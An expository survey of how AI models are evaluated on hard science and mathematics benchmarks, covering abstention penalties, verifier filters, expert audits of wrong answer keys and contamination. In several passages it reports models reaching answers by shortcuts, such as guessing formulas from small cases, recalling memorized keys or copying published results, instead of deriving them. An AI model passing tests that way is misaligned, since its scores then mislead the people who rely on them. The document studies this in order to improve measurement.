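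Leading models differ widely on this measure. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In late October, the company's announcement *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both of these models ran at maximum effort.

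The penalty also changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, although its published rates imply that it got only about 59% right and about 5% wrong. A penalty of roughly half a point per wrong answer would tie the two models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and avoiding wrong answers a weight of 5%, so developers have some reason to discourage guessing.

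AA-Omniscience tests recall, so a wrong answer on it is an invented fact rather than a skipped derivation. Its rates may be a poor guide to scientific problems, where a model may find out only after a long attempt that it can't derive the answer.

### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty and threshold in each question. This works only if models act on the numbers, and recent experiments suggest that models respond more to the wording.

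*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 four-option questions. The prompt told them to privately estimate their chance of being right, answer only if it was above a threshold between 0% and 100%, and otherwise reply "5" to ask a better-informed model for help. A prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model paraphrase the prompt 20 times. With 13 of the paraphrases, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at the 100% threshold.

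*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering a way to abstain. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models and short factual questions. The stated rule gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and the threshold itself, such as 0.75, for an abstention. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

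The threshold, by contrast, made almost no difference. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the stricter threshold led to slightly fewer abstentions, when it should have led to more. A sentence that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold raised the rate to 55%. The abstentions that Ren and colleagues recorded may therefore be due as much to the permission to abstain as to the warnings against shortcuts.

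Poor self-knowledge is only part of the problem. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them its chance of being right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% still changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions by less than four percentage points.

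*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) builds the rule into the training reward, using a rescaled version of the same penalty. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and an abstention scores zero.

Moon fine-tuned one small model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of the questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a more lenient 30%, which it had not seen in training. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of the questions, but more than 93% after Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words". A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same added sentence also removed its tendency to withhold answers.

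These are small models answering factual questions, and the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, those four would still have scored better by declining every question. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that separate models, each trained for a single penalty, did better at high penalties than an external filter. In a benchmark, it is safer to check whether abstention rises with the stated penalty before treating abstention as a sign of caution.

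### Leaving the decision to a filter

A separate system can decide which answers to release, rather than leaving the model to decide when to abstain. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites a solver's answer as a chain of steps. Each step must rest on a citation, a computation or something given in the problem. Model judges then check the steps, and the system certifies the answer or declines to.

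The results below are for the strongest combination of open models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students. The filter would improve the total score if the penalty per wrong answer were higher than the value in the last column, which is calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark | First answers that were right | Attempts certified | Certified answers that were right | Break-even penalty |
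|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (100 questions) | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% | 0.65 points |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% | 0.58 points |
| MATH-500 (100 problems) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 5.7 points |

The filter doesn't solve more problems. On GPQA, it released right answers on about 31% of attempts, while the solver's first answers were right on 56%. It is worth using only where wrong answers are penalized, and the penalty needed to justify it is much lower on the two harder benchmarks than on the third. However, the AIME figure is based on only 19 certified answers, and the benchmarks differ in more than difficulty.

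A decline is also weak evidence that the system found a bad argument. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 88 ran to completion, but 52 of those ended because the system could not put the answer into the required form, so no judge evaluated them. On AIME, 69 of the 90 attempts ended in technical errors, and only 2 were recorded as declines. A benchmark that credits abstention would have to decide whether a crash counts as abstaining.

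A simpler filter did about as well. Gupta and colleagues sampled eight answers to each GPQA question and kept the most common one only when enough of the eight agreed, which used about as much output text as the verifier. Like the verifier, this filter released answers to 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The verifier's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so it may be due to chance. Voting compares only the final answers, so a shortcut that the model takes every time would pass.

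The verifier examines the reasoning, but its approval is not strong evidence of a derivation either. An outside model without the answer key reviewed all 105 certified GPQA arguments. It rejected 25 arguments whose answers matched the key, usually because a required step was unsupported or wrong. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since the reviewer saw a shortened version of each argument and no human expert checked its verdicts.

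## Expert checks of the answer keys of hard benchmarks

Every accuracy figure so far assumes that the reference answers are right and that the grader accepts all correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Yale-led audit in which physicists checked six physics benchmarks and found that both assumptions often fail. UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote the other three from scratch: the physics questions in HLE, CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level challenges with answers designed to resist guessing).

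The auditors sorted cases by what went wrong. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct key. In a grader error, the model's answer is right but the grader rejects it. A benchmark error is a defect in the question or key, which here includes leaving out an assumption that the solver needs and can't infer.

One HLE question describes the angles between four stars, as two observers see them, and asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄. The reference answer is −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The model answered 2 − √2, or about 0.59. According to the auditor, the algebra in the reference solution is correct but the final arithmetic is wrong.

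One PHYBench problem shows a typical grader error. Three balls tied together by a rope support a fourth ball of weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18, after multiplying the top and bottom by √6. PHYBench's grader scores how closely two expressions match and can give partial credit, but it gave this answer zero.

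The table below gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol before and after the corrections, averaged over several attempts at each question. The last column is each score multiplied by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Right answers per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
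| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.7 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

The scores rise for different reasons. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model gets credit for many more answers, mostly because a better grader replaced one that compared expressions by fixed rules. Auditors reviewed 130 rejected answers on these two benchmarks and attributed 88 of the rejections to the grader, 39 to the question or key, and 3 to the model. On HLE-Physics, the model gets credit for slightly fewer answers than before, but its score rises because the auditors removed 86 questions.

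Grader errors can also change which model comes first. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 20 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on PHYBench. Afterwards, both scored about 90%.

### Which questions the auditors checked

On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions. The auditors reviewed only the 98 questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt. They found a defective question or key in 86, a grader error in 4 and a model error in 8. They then dropped those 86 questions and tested the models on the remaining 116.

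The same model had just answered 104 of those 116 questions correctly, so it was likely to do well on them again. Nobody checked the 104 for defects. Dropping questions only from a model's failures raises its score, but the bias is probably small here. If 20 of the 104 were also defective, removing them would lower the corrected score by about two points.

The accuracy of the labels matters more. On HLE-Physics and the three benchmarks from public sources, the reviewers were physics PhD students who saw a preliminary review written by an AI model, which may have nudged them towards the same conclusion. Even so, two students reviewing the same case agreed only 71% of the time, and a third review settled the disagreements. On HLE-Physics, 13 of the disagreements were over whether the benchmark or the model was wrong. If all 13 questions had stayed in the set and the model had failed every one,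 its corrected score would be about 71%, still far above 47%.

Another check of HLE physics found a lower defect rate. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 (16%) had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible, while the Yale-led audit found defects in 86 of 202 (43%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the audit also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as defects. It also included multiple-choice and recall questions, which Yeadon and colleagues left out. They dropped another 11 questions during labeling, some of them because they were ill-posed. The share of HLE physics questions with a plainly wrong key could therefore be well below 43%.

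Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They found defects in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The grader stayed the same, so the rise in the model's score from 61.0% to 87.2% came almost entirely from correcting the questions and keys. Adding a missing assumption could make a question easier, although Ansari and colleagues say that the repairs did not simplify the physics. Only one specialist reviewed each question.

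The audit also found real failures by the model. In one HLE question, the model correctly worked out three numbers (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts, then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. In another, three of the four attempts reached a wrong answer because they took a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity instead of deriving it, which can be a shortcut.

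### The gap on CritPt

The original CritPt score of 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis. According to its *CritPt Benchmark* page, the company runs all 70 problems through the official grading server, without the software that lets a model act as an agent. The official answers are private, so the auditors derived their own. They covered 56 of the 70 problems because they lacked specialists for the rest.

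On those 56 problems, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before any repairs to the questions. Repairing 19 questions and dropping 2 raised the score to 87.5%. About nine tenths of the 55-point gap therefore closed before the repairs. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap reflects differences in evaluation rather than defects in the questions, citing the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

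The choice of problems can explain only a small part of the gap. A score of 32.3% on 70 problems equals 22.6 right answers. Even if all of these had been on the 56 audited problems, the score there would have been 40%, which leaves more than 42 points unexplained. Besides changing the grader, the audit used new reference answers and gave GPT-5.6-Sol tools. The reviewers could also use AI tools if they verified the results themselves, which may explain some of the agreement between their answers and the model's. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap the official grader caused without the official answers or the original verdicts on individual problems.

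Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic also obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, and that its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Anthropic has an interest in high scores for its own models, and it used a different judge and question set. Still, two groups working separately found many defects in CritPt, and both measured scores close to 90% after correcting them.

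### How filtering concentrates defects

The way developers select hard questions can produce this many defects even when the question writers are careful. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), HLE's organizers put every submitted question to several AI models and automatically rejected those that the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempted submissions produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly, and expert review reduced these to 2,500. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a question with an exact answer was rejected if a model got it right.

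A question can pass this filter because it is hard or because its answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong, a model's correct answer won't match it, so the question passes.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, of which 30 (3%) are defective, and no model ever matches a defective key. If the models solve 60% of the 970 sound questions, 388 sound questions survive along with all 30 defective ones. Defective questions then make up 7% of the survivors. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 49 of those survive, and the defective share rises to 38%. In general, if a share e of the drafts is defective and the models solve a share a of the sound ones, the defective share after filtering is

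e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

Contributors therefore have to be more careful as models improve. If models solve 95% of sound questions, contributors would have to cut the error rate among drafts from 3% to about 0.4% to keep the share of defective questions at 7%.

Later reviews can remove some of these defects, but HLE's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article also reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check HLE's chemistry and biology answers and concluded that about 29% were incorrect or misleading. HLE's organizers later checked the answers themselves and put the rate at 18%.

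Contributors could have been fairly careful even if the higher figure is correct. About 19% of HLE's attempted submissions got past the models. If that 19% included every defective question, an error rate of 5.4% across all attempted submissions would have been enough to make 29% of the questions that got past the models defective.

The same effect helps researchers find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam, including one that listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The Yale-led audit also saved effort by reviewing only the HLE questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept failing. This selection explains why 88% of the questions it reviewed were defective, and it makes that figure a poor estimate of the defect rate across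 HLE.

As models improve, defective questions make up a growing share of the ones they still fail. The highest score on the original HLE in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* is 61.4%, by Claude Opus 5.5. If 20% of the questions had keys that no model could match, those questions would account for about half of its failures, and its failure rate would overstate how much of the science it can't solve.

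### What a defective key does to shortcuts

When the key is wrong, answer-only grading rewards shortcuts but not sound derivations. A solver who derives 2 − √2 for the question about the stars gets no credit. To earn credit, a solver has to guess −√2, remember it from a leaked key or make the arithmetic mistake that produced the key.

Some questions can't be answered. One in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three options (330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds) but gives no distance or timing data. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly replied that the question did not contain enough information and scored zero, while a blind guess would have had a one-in-three chance of being marked correct.

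Wrong keys can also hide differences in scientific ability between models. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions have wrong keys. One model derives 60 of the other 80 answers and scores 60. A second model derives only 50 but has memorized 10 of the wrong keys, so it also scores 60. A model that only derives its answers can't score more than 80 on this benchmark unless it makes the same mistakes as the key, so a higher score would be a reason to suspect memorization. Researchers could test for memorization directly by counting how often a model matches keys that they know to be wrong.

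That test would work only for definite errors. Many defective questions instead omit an assumption that a solver can often guess. One CritPt problem asks for the energy of a system of interacting spins without saying which of two common definitions of the spin operators to use. The two definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a solver has to guess the author's definition to get credit.

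The CMT-Benchmark results suggest that this happens often. On the original version, GPT-5.6-Sol earned credit at least once on 36 of the 50 questions. Since 30 of the 50 were defective, at least 16 of the 36 were defective too. Credit on a question that doesn't determine an answer is weak evidence of a derivation, though the model might have reasoned well on all 16.

A strict grader can favor memorization even when the answer key is right. PHYBench's grader may reject a correct expression for the tension in a rope because it is written in a different but equivalent form. A model that remembers the published solution is more likely to produce the accepted form than one that derives the answer.

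Wrong answer keys also affect the audits of written solutions, in which Ren and colleagues found that shortcuts were most common on HLE. If a sound derivation doesn't match a wrong key, the audits count it as a failure without a shortcut. They therefore underestimate the chance that a model takes a shortcut after failing. HLE probably has more such cases than the textbook sets, so that chance may increase more with difficulty than the earlier estimate suggests.

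Flawed benchmarks could have a more lasting effect when they are used in training. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimizing a model for scores on them risks reinforcing incorrect behavior and penalizing correct reasoning.

### Revised versions of HLE and CritPt

The organizers revised HLE early on to remove questions that a web search could answer. According to Scale Labs, the research arm of one of the two organizations behind HLE, they found these questions using models with web search and replaced some of them from a reserve. This makes answers harder to look up, but it doesn't correct a wrong key. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted.

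*HLE-Verified* (2026) classifies defects in the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. *ATLAS* (2026), which uses the resulting dataset, reports that 668 of the 2,500 questions are in a "gold" set, 1,143 were revised and 689 are uncertain. The share of wrong answers may be lower than the 73% of questions that were revised or uncertain, because the defects include unnecessary steps and formatting errors in the worked solution, which do not affect answer-only grading.

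In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version. According to Artificial Analysis, HLE's developers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities. They also divided the set into 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, with a separate score for each half. Researchers can therefore measure shortcuts on the reasoning questions alone.

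Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% on HLE-Diamond and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5's score is about 7 points higher than its score on the original HLE, a much smaller difference than the 31-point rise in the Yale-led audit. The two differences are not directly comparable. HLE-Diamond covers all subjects and includes 272 questions with images, while the company's original HLE score uses text-only questions. The audit dropped only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, whereas HLE-Diamond may exclude easy questions as well as defective ones.

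In August 2026, Artificial Analysis made its grading of HLE and other tests more robust, and scores rose slightly. That fits the audit, which attributed only 4 of the 98 rejected HLE answers to grader error.

CritPt v2, an official revision of CritPt, gives models a tool for running code. When it came out, seven leading models all solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%. The best score on the original set is still 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. This difference supports the audit's finding that the original scores were too low, though the code tool may account for some of it.

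Artificial Analysis then dropped those 30 problems from its index, leaving 40. This makes the test harder but also applies the filter again. If three defective problems were among those 40, they would make up 4% of the full CritPt v2 set and 7.5% of the hard one.

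## Answers that resist guessing and problems that cannot be looked up

Correcting an answer key lets sound derivations earn credit, but shortcuts that reach the same answer still earn it. Benchmark designers who want to keep answer-only grading have two main defenses. They can ask for an answer that a model is very unlikely to reach without doing the calculation, or write problems whose answers the model has not seen and can't find. Both are meant to lower g, the chance that a shortcut succeeds where a derivation has failed.

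### What makes an answer hard to guess

CritPt, released in September 2025, has unusually explicit rules. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) warn that memorable results in physics often take familiar values such as 0, 1/2 or π, regardless of the system or the route to the answer. Topological numbers, for example, can be the same for materials with completely different microscopic details. A model may therefore get the right number by guessing 0 or by analyzing the wrong system.

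CritPt's contributors instead ask for quantities that depend on the particular system, so that faulty reasoning leads to a different answer. Most final answers include at least one such quantity in a complicated form, such as a decimal to several places, a large whole number or a formula that depends on the number of dimensions. If a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model submits a short program, and the grader runs it on test cases. If a yes-or-no question is essential, it comes with several related ones, and the model has to answer them all correctly.

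The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, which partly inspired these rules, in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an exact algebraic expression. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who wrote problems for the hardest of FrontierMath's four tiers recalls a stricter rule that each answer had to be a single exact number with at least 20 or so digits.

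The chance that a single guess earns credit depends on the form of the answer and on what the guesser already knows.

| Answer | What the guesser knows | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Five yes-or-no questions, with credit only for all five | Nothing | 1 in 32 |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | The range | 1 in 1,000 |
| Decimal between 0 and 1, to six places | The range | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same decimal, with a 5% tolerance | The order of magnitude | About 1 in 23 |
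| Sum of two terms with whole-number coefficients from 1 to 9 | The two terms | 1 in 81 |
| Whole number with 20 digits | The number of digits | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁹ |

Extra digits help only if the grader checks them. With the 5% tolerance that Ren and colleagues allowed, a guesser who knows the order of magnitude is over 40 times more likely to guess a decimal, however many digits it has, than a whole number from 0 to 999. CritPt's experts set the tolerances for its problems, so its protection against guessing depends on their choices as well as on the length of the answers.

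Formulas can also be easier to guess than they look. The answer to PHYBench's string problem, 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, is the sum of two forces. Apart from mg, the simplest force that the given quantities can form is mv₀²/l. A solver who assumes a sum of the two only has to guess the coefficients.

### Long answers without a proof

A long answer makes a random guess very unlikely to succeed, but many shortcuts don't rely on random guessing. In the problem about the longest round trip through 1,038 points on a circle, the model's guessed formula gives 537,686. The chance of picking that number at random from all six-digit numbers is 1 in 900,000, but a model that has spotted the pattern only has to substitute 1,038 into the formula. The answer's length comes from the large number in the problem rather than from a long argument.

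Even a few problems whose answers can be extrapolated from small cases can greatly increase the share of correct answers that come from shortcuts. If a model derives 10% of the answers on a benchmark and otherwise guesses six-digit decimals blindly, guesses make up about one in 110,000 of its correct answers. If one problem in ten instead has a pattern that the model can extrapolate, and extrapolation gives the right answer 30% of the time, then g, the chance of answering correctly without a derivation, averages 0.03, and shortcuts produce 21% of the correct answers.

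Such experiments are easy on FrontierMath because models can run Python code while they work. Each run can last at most 30 seconds, which rules out some long searches but leaves time to check small cases. Wrong answers also carry no penalty. Ho and colleagues attribute the shortcuts they found on FrontierMath to its answer format, since a grader that receives only a number or an expression can't check for a proof.

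An early remark by FrontierMath's first author, Elliot Glazer, suggests that these shortcuts were more common on harder problems. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes it in a discussion of OpenAI's o3. About 40% of the problems that models had solved by then were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3, but most of the Tier 3 solutions and many of the Tier 2 solutions came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". If "most" means 60% and "many" means 30%, shortcuts produced about a fifth of all the solutions.

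This comparison is useful because the tiers share one benchmark and one general answer format, whereas the tiers in the scientific audit came from different sources. But it is very informal, since Glazer gave no counts and did not define a heuristic shortcut, and the article's author was unsure what the remark meant.

Epoch AI later added Tier 4, and in June 2026 it released a second version of the benchmark. For this version, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The changelog lists no change aimed at heuristic solutions.

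Some of the errors may arise because the answers were designed to resist guessing. A slip in a prefactor or an unstated convention may leave a topological number unchanged, but it usually changes a long decimal. The CritPt problem about interacting spins, which left a definition unstated, is an example. Because a problem writer's mistakes affect such answers as much as a model's do, designers who make answers harder to guess also need to check their answer keys and problem statements more carefully.

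No study appears to have measured shortcut rates on the same problems with and without guess-resistant answers. The closest evidence is PHYBench's low shortcut rate in the scientific audit. Ren and colleagues also plotted shortcut rates against how easily a solver could search for the answer, and found more shortcuts where searching was easier. But the plot covers only six models and relies on the first, less accurate auditor. The benchmarks also differ in subject as well as format. In a cleaner test, models would give the same result as a formula, as a number to six digits, and as a choice among five options, and experts would audit the solutions.

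### Problems that nobody has published

A model can recall even a guess-resistant answer if it has seen it before, so CritPt uses only unpublished problems. Some alter a published result, some apply a known method to a new system, and others ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out. Zhu and colleagues expect such niche material to stay unpublished. They released the solution to one of the 71 challenges and kept the other 70 private.

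FrontierMath's problems are mostly private too, but OpenAI has access to many of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the rest, which allows a test for leakage.

In the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were among the 20 held-out ones. These results give no sign that OpenAI's access raised its models' Tier 4 scores. Comparing the two sets cannot show whether models guessed formulas,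 because guessing should work equally well on both.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, the most recent set of this kind. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve without AI. They asked contributors for problems from current research whose solutions were easy to check, difficult to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used results from their notes, while others changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their papers. Unlike HLE's organizers, Chandra and colleagues did not filter out problems that AI could solve, a practice that raises the proportion of defective items.

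They also turned formulas into numbers so that the grader would not have to compare equivalent expressions. One problem asks how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, convert to photons by scattering off electrons in a solid. The natural answer is a formula, so they added values for the interaction strength, the axion's speed, the refractive index and the energy of the material's electron oscillations (16.6 electronvolts, or eV), and asked for the rate at axion masses of 25 eV and 15 eV.

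The second rate is probably zero, because a slow axion with 15 eV of energy can't excite an oscillation that requires 16.6 eV. A model could guess this, but the answer must also include the first rate, which is hard to guess. CritPt's sets of yes-or-no questions work the same way.

Converting to numbers also narrows what the grader can check. The original question covers both fast and slow axions, but the numbers test only the slow case. A correct number doesn't show that the model derived the general formula, since it may have calculated the two values directly.

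Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leakage, because some contributors used AI tools while solving their own problems. One solution appeared in print after the tests. The full list of problems is now public, so future models may train on it.

### With and without the web

Even if a problem is unpublished, a model can still find related work during the test. Chandra and colleagues ran five agents on their problems twice, once with web search and once without. The agents could run programs both times.

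| Problems solved, out of 50 | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |
| Mean | 35.4 | 34.8 |

Web search made little difference on average, and with one run per condition, gaps of a few problems may be chance. GPT-6 Astra failed three more problems without search, but it wrongly rejected two of these as impossible. GLM 5.3 did better without search, mainly because its run with search made an early sign error in a group of linked problems that affected the rest of the group.

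An agent could solve these problems offline only if it already knew much of the literature. Many of them depend on detailed formulas from papers that the agents did not receive, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Agents without web access therefore can't look up these formulas, but they can still recall any they have memorized.

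Whether recalling a formula is a shortcut depends on the problem. Several *TheoPhysEval* problems are meant to be solved by adapting a published method, so taking an equation from the source paper is legitimate, but skipping the adaptation would be a shortcut. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so the score of 49 out of 50 doesn't show how often the solver skipped it.

CritPt allows a rougher comparison. GPT-5 averaged around 10% when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web, a difference of about two problems out of 70. The small gain suggests that few of the answers were available online, though a model that failed most of the problems may also have been poor at using what it found.

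Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are private and looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics. Search can still give a model a shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and a preliminary analysis suggests that it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

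A mathematician who found the preprint would have used it too, and the rules allowed it. But the problem no longer tested the work its author intended. This kind of contamination is harder to prevent than a leaked answer. An author can search for a problem's answer, but the result that makes the problem easy may be in an old paper on another subject.

All these comparisons measure accuracy, not how many solutions used a shortcut in each condition. Without the web, a model might derive a result it would otherwise have looked up, or it might guess.

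### Altered versions of known problems

Researchers can also change a known problem so that a remembered answer is wrong. This method became popular with school mathematics. GSM1k consists of new word problems in the style of GSM8K, while GSM-Symbolic varies the names and numbers in existing ones. MATH-Perturb changes competition problems, sometimes so that the original solution method no longer works. Ren and colleagues cite GSM1k as evidence that contamination can inflate scores, and the other two as evidence that performance can fall sharply when a problem changes.

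The gap between the old and new scores depends on ability as well as memorization. Suppose a model can derive 60% of the answers on either set and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the old problems. It scores 68% on the old set and 60% on the new one, a gap of 8 points. With the same amount of memorization, the gap would be 1 point if the model could derive 95% of the answers and 18 points if it could derive 10%. So a strong model may have memorized a great deal without showing a large gap, and memorization inflates scores most on hard problems.

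How much an altered problem blocks also depends on what changed. New numbers make a remembered answer useless, but the model can still apply a remembered method without understanding why it works. To block that as well, the change has to make the old method fail. (The renaming test for the train puzzles needs no new attempt, since it rechecks the original answer.)

One *TheoPhysEval* problem changes a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the paper's five-dimensional formulas and got the wrong answer. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a related paper instead of those specified in the problem, a mistake it did not make offline. Grading only the final answers was enough to catch the copying in these cases.

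*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of problems built on this idea. In its 63 Reproduce problems, models must derive published results in theoretical physics. Its 43 Discover problems change a condition, and models must work out what follows. In one of these, four roots of an equation merge at one point, so a calculation for an isolated pair of roots no longer holds. The table gives the share of problems on which a model got every part right, for the four models with scores available in all three settings.

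| | Reproduce, no tools | Discover, no tools | Discover, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 56% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 19% | 40% |

Without tools, three of the four models did worse on the altered problems, as one would expect if they had recalled some of the published results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen related results in training. But the Discover problems may also be harder, since they are not matched versions of the Reproduce ones. Most Discover problems have five parts, while most Reproduce problems have four. If a model had an independent 85% chance of getting each part right, the extra part alone would lower its score from 52% to 44%.

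The tools included programs for algebra and a way to look things up. With them, calculation errors across five models fell from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The tools did not prevent models from using a result outside the conditions where it holds, a mistake that altered problems can expose. The settings with and without tools also differed in how much reasoning they allowed, so tools may not explain the whole change.

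In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination directly by altering 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. Several copies of a model each deleted parts of a question, rewrote it and added irrelevant material. Another copy then answered from the combined versions. In the control condition, a single copy passed on the question as completely as it could.

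Several models gave better answers when the questions were damaged, although damage should not help. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the fragments had triggered memories of the benchmark. A more innocent explanation is that the control used one intermediary, while the damaged versions could come from many, and those intermediaries may have filled in one another's gaps or passed on hints from their own reasoning. Researchers could test which explanation is right by repeating the experiment with newly written questions, which no model can have memorized.

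### Replacing problems as they age

Unpublished and altered problems become less useful as they spread, so some designers plan to keep replacing them. Zhang and colleagues intend to add dated problems from new papers to *PHYRD* and keep the old versions so that scores remain comparable. They have not yet reported results for any additions. Dated problems help only if they are newer than a model's training data, and even then the model may find the source paper on the web.

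Automatic generation could make benchmark questions cheaper to replace. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions from textbook chapters. One model constructs a chain of reasoning steps, then writes a question to fit it, and a second model checks the result. Experts reviewed a random tenth of the questions and found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance questions.

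Fresh questions of this kind help against memorized answers, but they are all multiple-choice, so a solver can guess more easily or work backwards from the options.

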